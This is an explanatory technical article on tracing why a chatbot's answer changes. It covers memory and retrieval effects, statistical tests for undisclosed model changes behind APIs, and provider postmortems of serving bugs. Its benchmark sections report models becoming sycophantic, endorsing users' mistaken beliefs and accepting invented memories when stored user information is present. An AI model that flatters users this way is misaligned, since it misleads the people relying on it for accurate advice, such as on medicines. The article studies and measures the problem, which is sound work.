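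The removal step can fail if the same information is still in an old chat. A Claude user can turn off "Search and reference chats" during the test. The test is harder in ChatGPT because OpenAI's full removal procedure includes deleting the original chat, which destroys evidence. Deletions can also take time to reach the whole system. A developer with a log can avoid these problems by editing the memory text in the recorded request.

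### Stored, retrieved and influential entries

An entry can be in the user's list without reaching the context, and it can reach the context without affecting the answer. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Stored: the entry appears in the list of memories or in a data export.
- Retrieved: the entry appears in the logged context, in ChatGPT's "Sources" under the reply, or in the result of a search of past chats.
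- Influential: the answer changes when someone removes or replaces the entry.

The "Sources" list can be incomplete, so an entry's absence from it proves little.

A memory's retrieval is weak evidence that it influenced the answer, because memory systems retrieve many memories that the answer doesn't need. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026, *OP-Bench*) asked memory systems questions unrelated to the user's history, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS when the user mostly talks about cooking. The systems still returned many memories, most of them with little similarity to the question. For questions that only looked related to the user, the memories returned by one system, MemU, had an average similarity of about 80 per cent to the question, although a good answer didn't need them.

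The rule for selecting entries can change an answer even if the entries stay the same. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passes on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60 per cent cut inappropriate use of unrelated memories from 50 per cent of test cases to zero. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the strict filter was removing nearly everything. An entry close to such a threshold may pass for one wording of the question and not for another, so a user could see the model use a fact on some days but not on others.

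Asking the model what it remembers is a poor way to establish any of the three claims, especially if the question suggests an answer. Hu and colleagues asked models about invented memories and scored how well each model rejected them, where 100 meant complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. A model may therefore answer "yes" to "Didn't I tell you I take a blood thinner?" even if its memory has no such entry.

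### How memory makes models agree with users

PersistBench has 500 cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories in the system prompt. In 200 cases, the question is about one part of the user's life, and a memory from another part doesn't belong in the answer. In another 200, the question calls for an objective answer, but the memories include one of the user's beliefs or traits. In the last 100, the answer needs a fact from the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models and had another model judge the replies.

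The median failure rate was 53 per cent for unrelated memories and 97.8 per cent for beliefs. GPT-5.2 did best, with 4 and 59 per cent respectively. A model was counted as failing a case if any one of its three replies failed. If the replies were independent, the median rate for a single reply was between 22 and 53 per cent for unrelated memories, and between 72 and 98 per cent for beliefs. The cases were also unusually hard, because a search program had looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The figures show that a stored belief can sway nearly every model, but they don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

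Two of the study's controls match steps in the memory test. Swapping memories at random between cases cut the use of unrelated memories to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate, so most of the failures depended on the particular entries. Turning memory off substantially reduced agreement with the user's beliefs but did not eliminate it.

The memory entry responsible may be about a different subject from the question. Among the cases with unrelated memories, the failure rate was highest, at 61 per cent, when the question was about health and the memories were about education and formative experiences. An investigator who checks only the entries about medicines could miss the cause.

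OP-Bench uses longer histories. Hu and colleagues based its 1,700 questions on dialogues involving 20 people and tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent. A third of that score measures repetition in the replies, which has little to do with a changed answer. The questions that contained a false statement connected to the user's profile are more relevant. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these statements fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. A fork that tests the user's last message with memory off may therefore underestimate that message's influence with memory on.

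Both benchmarks use artificial memories or questions, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

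| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in sycophancy with either real chats or memory profiles. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with real chats, but not with memory profiles. Its sycophancy also rose by 15 points with unrelated synthetic conversations, so any long context may affect some models.

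The memory profile was a short description that a model had written from the same chats, accompanied by a prompt to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that the prompt mattered more than the information about the user. If they are right, turning memory off could change an answer even when no single entry is responsible, so the test also needs a run in which irrelevant text replaces the memory.

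### What extraction loses

Bensal and colleagues compared how a full conversation and the memory saved from it affect a model's answers. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about a science, medical or moral question, then asked the model that question without context, with the full conversation, or with only what a memory system had kept. They measured how often a model that was right without context switched to the user's wrong option when given the conversation or the memory.

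For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, this happened in 5.7 per cent of cases with the full conversation, 41.2 per cent with Mem0, 34.3 per cent with MemOS and 18.1 per cent with Zep. On the science and medical questions, the rate was 1.1 per cent with the full conversation and between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent with memory, compared with 1.3 per cent when the questions were asked again without context. The large effect is therefore specific to moral questions, where a model may reasonably treat a user's stated values as relevant. For a question about medicines, the science and medical rates are the better guide.

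The rates also depended on how the earlier conversation had gone. These are the results for moral questions:

| Earlier conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the user's error | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant contested it | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant contested it and the user accepted the correction | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

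With Mem0, the assistant's objection made almost no difference. Bensal and colleagues attribute this to Mem0's focus on what the user says, whereas Zep also records what the assistant says. When the user retracted the error, the rate fell sharply for all three systems. Someone who corrects a mistaken belief in a chat should therefore state the correction in their own message, because a correction written only by the model may not reach the next session.

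The text around the memories also mattered. In a separate comparison on moral questions, the rate was 31.2 per cent with extracted memories in the usual memory prompt. It fell to 21.4 per cent when the original conversation replaced the memories in that prompt, and to 20.0 per cent when the extracted memories went into the prompt normally used for the conversation. Bensal and colleagues mostly blame extraction, and the content did have the larger effect across all their comparisons, but in this one the prompt mattered about as much. A provider could therefore change an answer by rewording the instructions around the memories, even if every entry stays the same.

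### When memory improves the answer

Accurate memories can also correct answers. When the user had been right in the earlier conversation, a model corrected 38 to 43 per cent of the science and medical answers it had got wrong without context, and 72 to 87 per cent of the moral ones. The moral figures probably rest on very few cases, because GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong without context.

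PersistBench includes 100 cases that a model can't answer well without a remembered fact. The median failure rate on these cases was 16.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only two, while GPT-4o, which rarely misused unrelated memories, failed 53. A model may seem resistant to misleading memories partly because it makes little use of memories in general.

The test shows that the entry caused the difference, but it doesn't show whether the entry is true, so the answer with memory off isn't a neutral standard. If an entry correctly records that the user takes a blood thinner, "no" with memory on may be the better-informed reply, and "yes" with memory off may be dangerous.

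### Documents and web results

Retrieved passages need the same tests, but a live search can return different passages on each replay. Reusing the saved passages in every replay tests how the model uses them, while running a new search each time tests the search. The record should also include the search query if the product shows it.

A developer can hold the passages fixed by making the search tool return the saved text. An ordinary user can turn web search off and paste the passages into the message. Pasted text may affect the model differently from a search result, so the user should compare the model's answer using Monday's pasted passages with its answer using Friday's.

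If Monday's passages produce "yes" in nearly every replay and Friday's produce "no", the change in passages is enough to explain the change in the answer. The investigator can then narrow the cause to a single passage or sentence by replacing parts of the text, as with a long conversation. If both sets of passages produce "no", the cause is elsewhere.

Skipping the fixed test can make a search problem look like chance. Suppose a search returns one set of pages 60 per cent of the time and another set 40 per cent. The model answers "no" in 10 per cent of replies with the first set and 90 per cent with the second. Replays with live search will then give "no" about 42 per cent of the time, so the answer looks unstable. Sorting the same replays by the pages they used shows that the answer is fairly stable within each set.

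To find out why the pages changed, the investigator can run Monday's exact query again. If it still returns Monday's pages, the product probably sent a different query on Friday. If it returns Friday's pages, the search service or the pages themselves have changed, and the saved text will show which.

Memory may be behind a different query, since remembered details can shape a web search. A test with four conditions can separate this route from memory's direct effect on the model:

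| "No" replies out of 20 | Saved passages | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 4 | 16 |
| Memory off | 3 | 4 |

In these counts, memory makes a large difference when the search is live but almost none when the passages are fixed. A remembered detail, such as an interest in herbal remedies, has probably led the search to pages with a warning. An investigator who tested only the saved passages would wrongly conclude that memory had no effect. Switching memory on and off without also fixing the passages would show the effect but not the search's role in it.

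### Stale, conflicting and mistaken entries

A stale entry was true when the system stored it but is now outdated. If the user stopped taking a blood thinner in June and the entry dates from March, the model may keep warning about interactions with the drug. To test for this, the investigator updates only the outdated fact and replays the question. A few organisations still use an older version of Claude's memory that refreshes every 24 hours, so a correction made in the morning may still be missing that afternoon.

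Entries can also disappear without any action by the user. OpenAI says the information ChatGPT draws from chat history can change as it updates what seems most useful. According to Anthropic, in some organisations with a retention period for chats, Claude deletes entries not updated within that period, and it can remove part of an entry and keep the rest. An entry that lost "until June" but kept "takes a blood thinner" would be worse than no entry. The investigator needs dated copies to detect such changes, though some ChatGPT accounts offer a version history of saved memories.

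Conflicting entries can make an answer alternate. If the store contains both "takes a blood thinner" and "stopped taking a blood thinner", the answer may depend on which one the system retrieves, or on which comes first if it retrieves both. The investigator should replay the question with each entry alone, with both in either order, and with neither. If each entry alone gives a stable answer and the two together give a mixture, the conflict is a better explanation than chance. Bensal and colleagues summarize each conversation as an alternative to extraction. They expect contradictions to build up because their method has no way to reconcile new information with old summaries.

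A memory system can also attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. When Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would include them, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41 to 20 per cent. But the system often combined the user's misconception and the assistant's correction into one contradictory belief, which it attributed to the user. An entry that begins "User believes" may therefore describe something the user never said.

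Sometimes the error comes from the model itself. Suppose it misreads a leaflet on Tuesday and tells the user that their medicines interact, and the product saves "User's medicines interact" as a fact. The model then repeats the mistake in new sessions on Friday and the following week. The user may take the agreement between sessions as confirmation, although the later answers all depend on Tuesday's misreading. Every replay that includes the saved entry will also repeat the mistake.

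To check the entry, an investigator can trace it back to the conversation it came from and then to the leaflet. It's best to keep old chats during an investigation, since deleting them would remove the evidence of the entry's origin but not the entry itself. If correcting the entry brings "yes" back, the entry was causing the error to persist. A developer who has the old transcript can also run the extraction step on it twenty times. If the false entry appears in most of the runs, the system will probably make the same mistake with other users, and correcting one user's memory won't be enough.

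## Testing whether the model behind a service has changed

Suppose an investigator has ruled out memory, retrieval and the earlier conversation, and twenty replays of Monday's context now all produce "no". Monday's "yes" may have been an unlikely random sample, or the provider may have changed the model, a setting or the software around it. An outsider can test for a change by comparing the service's behavior before and after the suspected date. This requires earlier records, so the tests work best when someone starts running them in advance.

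### A fixed set of questions

The simplest test is to save a set of questions with their exact settings, send them every day or week, and compare the answers. Each question should go in its own request because the order of questions can affect the answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a test in which several chatbots scored a list of items twice a day, in an order that changed daily. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The new order was the likely cause, since one more day of news could hardly explain the difference.

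*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily test of frontier models on about 105 everyday tasks, with a full run costing less than $50. In a trial from July 20 to 28, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance appeared to worsen, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with the test having detected that change, but in a later two-week run, scores also varied enough from day to day to reorder the top three models. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 105 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even when the model stays the same.

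Comparing the answers to each question gives more detail than comparing total scores. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between two versions of a system, t and t+1, as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where x is a question from the set and g(x) is the outcome that a version chooses, such as answering or refusing. A change from "safe" to "unsafe" leaves the type of outcome the same, so for a diagnosis g(x) should be the meaning of the answer.

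Chance alone makes D greater than zero, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model. He cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8 per cent of repeated questions in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. If the null test gives 7 per cent, a drift of 9 per cent between March and June is weak evidence of a change. A single reversal is even weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. Without repeated runs on both days, chance explains the result just as well.

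The test questions should be run with the same reasoning setting as the original conversation. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the share reached 90 per cent. A question set run only with reasoning on could miss a change that affects users who have turned it off.

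When a name such as "chat-latest" moves to a new snapshot, a developer can send the same questions to the old and new snapshots on the same day, without needing an earlier record. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that behaviour drifted under a Claude name that Anthropic documents as fixed, so a fixed snapshot is an imperfect standard. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The study links the drift to how often the model chose to reason before answering, and concludes that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour.

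### Logprob tracking

Question sets need many replies because each reply reveals only the tokens that the decoder happened to choose. Log probabilities show how likely the alternatives were. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes from a one-letter prompt:

1. Send "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Services that support this return between 5 and 20.
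2. Do this N times in each of the two periods.
3. List every token that appears in any of the replies. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period. If Tⱼᵢ is the value for token *i* in reply *j*, the average is āᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ.
5. Calculate the mean absolute difference between the two periods across all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|.
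6. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this B times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one: p̂ = (1/B) Σ_b 1{S⁽ᵇ⁾ ≥ S}.

The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the dates on the replies are arbitrary labels, so shuffling them should often produce a value of S as large as the real one. Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the first period and −0.35, −1.80 and −3.50 in the second. Then S = (0.15 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.15. Batch-dependent rounding changes the log probabilities slightly from one request to the next, so whether 0.15 is large depends on how much they normally fluctuate.

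Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change that affects questions about medicines, because further training usually alters all of a model's weights and so shifts its scores on unrelated text as well. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that comparing an original model with an altered version gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

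| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a lot, so the cost advantage is clearer than the advantage in overall accuracy. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and appear to cover one request per prompt each hour. The benchmark used ten replies per prompt from each model, so at that rate it would take ten hours to collect enough replies for one side of the comparison.

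Logprob tracking has the greatest advantage in sensitivity when changes are small. It reliably detected the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions were reliable only once a sixteenth of the weights were deleted, and model equality testing only once half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation, a form of training that takes little compute and makes much smaller changes to the model.

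### Undisclosed changes in the field

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for over four months. An endpoint is an address through which a provider serves a particular model. For each hour, they compared the previous 24 replies with the next 24. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

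This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nine were on Fireworks' 14 endpoints, and none were on OpenAI's 19. All but three affected open models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

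The 37 cases are good evidence that providers change endpoints without telling users, but nobody confirmed them individually. The strict rule would also have missed small changes. Some of the 37 changes may not have affected answers. On one endpoint, for example, the tokens' labels changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens.

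The main obstacle is access. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, and only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. Access can also disappear. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests sent through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there.

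### Tests that need only text

Model equality testing compares samples of ordinary replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service. They then measure how often two replies have the same character in the same position. If k(y, y′) is the number of matching positions, scaled to a standard range, the distance between the two sources P and Q is

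MMD = E[k(y, y′) within P] + E[k(y, y′) within Q] − 2E[k(y, y′) between P and Q]

When the sources are the same, replies from different samples match about as often as replies from the same sample, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same source match in 20 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 17. Before scaling, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17), or 6. A permutation test can estimate how often chance would produce a distance that large.

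With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against two alterations, lower numerical precision and watermarking. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that could alter replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to resellers and flagged some that claimed to offer GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample.

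A detected difference may not make the answers worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Other tests score features of each text and compare the scores. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores in two collections of texts, so it can detect a change in spread even if the average stays the same. An investigator can limit false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features and a significance level of 0.05, each test needs a p-value below 0.0025. The method distinguished older OpenAI models from one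 another, but it requires a lot of generated text and measures style more than content.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much shorter replies. They ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models have characteristic preferences even when asked to choose at random. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted source. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and the following formula combines them:

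T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

where J is the number of questions. The formula gives most weight to the strongest evidence. Four p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 combine to about 0.005, so one revealing question is enough.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time. A test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Detecting a completely different model is easier than detecting one small round of training. The test also often reported a difference when the researchers changed only a model's system prompt or settings. With GPT-6 Sol, it did so every time after the largest changes, such as giving the model a persona.

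A test that gives the same result under different prompts and settings would help distinguish a new model from a new system prompt. *KBF* (2026) is designed to do this, using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

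### B3IT and nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that looks for prompts on which a model's top tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, a small change to the model won't alter the output if one token is clearly ahead. But if two tokens are so close that rounding makes the output alternate between them, even a slight change to the weights can make the model always output one of them.

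B3IT finds such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different replies. For reference, it then collects 50 replies to each of five of these prompts. Each later test collects three more replies per prompt. For each prompt, the test calculates the total variation distance between the old and new replies, TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new proportions of token i. It then averages the distances across the five prompts.

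Three replies to one prompt are too few to show whether a tie has broken. When two tokens are evenly tied, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time, as they would be if the tie had broken. An unchanged tie gives an average TV of 0.25, compared with 0.5 when one token always wins. Averaging over five prompts reduces this noise. In their field test, the researchers also required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

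That test monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged changes on eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a model provider, confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model.

On an expanded benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

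| Method | Access needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Text | Changes in answers that matter to the developer |
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities | Frequent checks for very small changes |
| Model equality testing | Text, plus earlier replies or a reference model | Longer replies to a developer's own prompts |
| Short-list choices | Text, plus a trusted source | Cheap checks for a substituted model |
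| B3IT | First word of the output, low temperature | Small changes where log probabilities are unavailable |

The researchers found suitable prompts on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 inexpensive endpoints. B3IT can't be used at temperature zero with models that accept only their default temperature. Hidden reasoning can also prevent its use, because the first visible word may come after hundreds of unseen tokens. For many current closed models, the practical options are therefore fixed questions and choices from a short list.

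### Routing and chat products

All of these tests are weaker when only some requests go to a different model. Suppose a service sends 10 per cent of requests to a model that always answers "no", while the usual model always answers "yes". Replays will give "no" about 10 per cent of the time, which looks like ordinary chance variation. There is also a 12 per cent chance that none of twenty replays will reach the second model.

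*API-TAIL* (2026) tested this situation with 200 requests. Model equality testing and a similar method, both adjusted to tolerate ordinary differences between honest providers, never detected the 10 per cent substitution. API-TAIL's own method runs a copy of the advertised model and counts the replies that the copy would be very unlikely to produce. It detected the main substitutions in 33 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model and type of request. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Sol.

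If the likely substitute is known, an investigator can also use short-list choices to estimate its share of requests. When a fraction π of requests goes to the substitute, the probability of each choice should be (1 − π) times its probability under the usual model plus π times its probability under the substitute. The investigator finds the π that best fits the counts. In simulations by Miao and colleagues where half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 replies per question and 3 points with 200. Those simulations assumed that every request was equally likely to go to the substitute. In practice, a router may choose a model by the user's plan, the time of day or the subject of the message, so a question about colours may reach a different model from one about medicines.

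Chat products are harder to test because the app adds its own system prompt, routing and tools. An API test can miss a change in the app, or detect a change in a snapshot the app doesn't use. To test the app itself, a user can send the same few questions in temporary chats without personalization, using the same account and selecting the same model each time. A few dozen chats will reveal only large changes.

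### Connecting a change to a particular answer

Suppose logprob tracking detects a change on Wednesday, between Monday's "yes" and Friday's "no". That change could explain the different answer, but it may not have affected questions about medicines. The user's saved memory may also have changed that week. To find out whether the change to the service caused the different answer, the investigator has to replay the recorded contexts on the versions from before and after it.

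When both snapshots are still available, this means four sets of replays:

| "No" replies out of 20 | Old snapshot | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's context | 1 | 18 |
| Friday's context | 2 | 19 |

Here the new snapshot is enough to change the answer, and the context makes little difference. If only Friday's context on the new snapshot had produced mostly "no", the change would have required both that context and the new snapshot. For example, a memory entry that had no effect on the old snapshot might affect the new one. If Friday's context had produced "no" on both snapshots and Monday's on neither, the new snapshot would not be needed to explain the answer, whatever the monitoring showed.

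If the old version is no longer available, current replays can still rule out some explanations. If Monday's context still produces "yes" every time, Wednesday's change hasn't altered the answer to that context, unless the provider has since reversed it. If it now produces "no" in all twenty replays, the service may have changed, or Monday's "yes" may have been an unusual draw from a service whose answer to this context hasn't changed. For an open model, the investigator can run the original weights or use another provider that serves them, after checking that the provider's settings match.

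Developers can avoid this problem by including real, saved contexts from their product in the fixed set. If a medicines context produces "no" in one or two of twenty replays every day until Wednesday, and in eighteen of twenty from then on, while everything the developer sends stays the same, then something has almost certainly changed on the provider's side. To find out whether it was the weights, the routing or a hidden instruction, the developer would need the provider's records.

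## How developers traced changes in their own products

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have published accounts of how they traced faults in their own products. Outsiders can't check most of these accounts against the logs, and companies have an interest in describing faults as honest mistakes. Most of the complaints were about general quality, such as careless code or flattery, but the same kinds of fault can also change an answer from "yes" to "no".

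### Three bugs on Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, users began reporting worse replies from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when they became more frequent. It found the causes one at a time. An early notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, attributed 56.5 hours of degraded replies from Claude Opus 4.1 to an update to the software that runs the model. On September 9 the company's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two unrelated bugs, and the September 17 postmortem described three.

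The earliest bug, which began on August 5, sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window. An ordinary benchmark would have missed this. Even if every misrouted reply had been wrong, a test of 1,000 questions would have lost at most about 8 correct answers, and for a model that gets 80 per cent right, chance alone moves the score by about 13 answers. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers caused more requests to be misrouted. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 per cent of requests were misrouted.

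The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore got one bad reply after another while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other. If each message had instead faced a separate 16 per cent risk, nearly everyone who sent twenty would have had a few bad replies.

Replays can mislead when they all reach the same faulty server. Twenty requests can produce "no" every time, so the answer will look stable, and the usual confidence interval will be much too narrow because the replies aren't independent. An investigator can guard against this by repeating the test in new sessions, from another account and, if possible, through another company that offers the same model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on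 Google's Vertex AI, so replies from Vertex AI would nearly always have been normal.

The next bug, a faulty configuration introduced on August 25, was easier to recognise. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English could get Thai or Chinese characters mid-reply, or code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

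The third bug could remove the most likely token from consideration. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 at temperature zero on one type of chip and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which could make two operations identify different tokens as the most likely. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

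In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, removing the top token raises the second token's probability from 20 to 56 per cent. A model that would begin its reply with "Yes" 99 per cent of the time has to begin with something else if "Yes" is removed.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so the answer would have looked unstable in replays. Only a comparison with replays from before late August could have shown that the instability was new. Engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact method.

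Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so evaluations missed the damage. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random decline. The company promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. That is the right remedy for a routing bug, since a test on a correctly configured server can't detect requests sent to other servers.

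### A week of rejected hypotheses at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigation of Codex, a coding agent that lets a model read and edit files and run commands, had a less clear result. Users reported that Codex had become worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025, but OpenAI's own usage and main product figures showed no sign of a problem.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes how the team first removed differences between their own setup and their customers'. They moved everyone at OpenAI onto the external setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn pieces of software on or off. They also changed the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the reply. A small group then spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

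They found several small problems. Some older hardware did slightly worse on evaluations, so they took it out of service. Accuracy also fell with each compaction, the step in which Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary, and users were compacting more often. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made some replies switch language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

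The team also used evaluations to rule out web search and two months of prompt changes as causes. A difference between two contexts is only a possible cause until someone tests it. When the team compared the raw tokens sent to the model over several months, they found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, but concluded that these had no effect on performance.

The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. Users had also been connecting more tools to Codex, so part of the change may have come from their own setups. OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged a later, shorter incident on May 15, 2026, saying that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours, according to a secondary account, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026).

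### What a user's logs could establish

In early April 2026, a complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attracted wide attention on the software site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributed it to an executive at the chip company AMD. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) names her as Stella Laurenzo and credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. He posted it under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He says Claude produced the analysis from his logs of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls.

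According to the logs, the model read 6.6 files for each one it edited until February 12, and 2.0 in the two weeks from March 8. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6 to 34 per cent. Between March 5 and 12, Anthropic phased in a software setting that hid the model's reasoning. The analysis linked this setting to the reported decline in quality, which dated from March 8, when more than half of the reasoning was hidden.

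Vanik's own figures are evidence against that explanation. Each block of reasoning has a signature, and where both were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. Estimated from signature length, the typical amount of reasoning had already fallen by about 67 per cent in late February, before Anthropic began hiding it. Reads per edit had also fallen by then.

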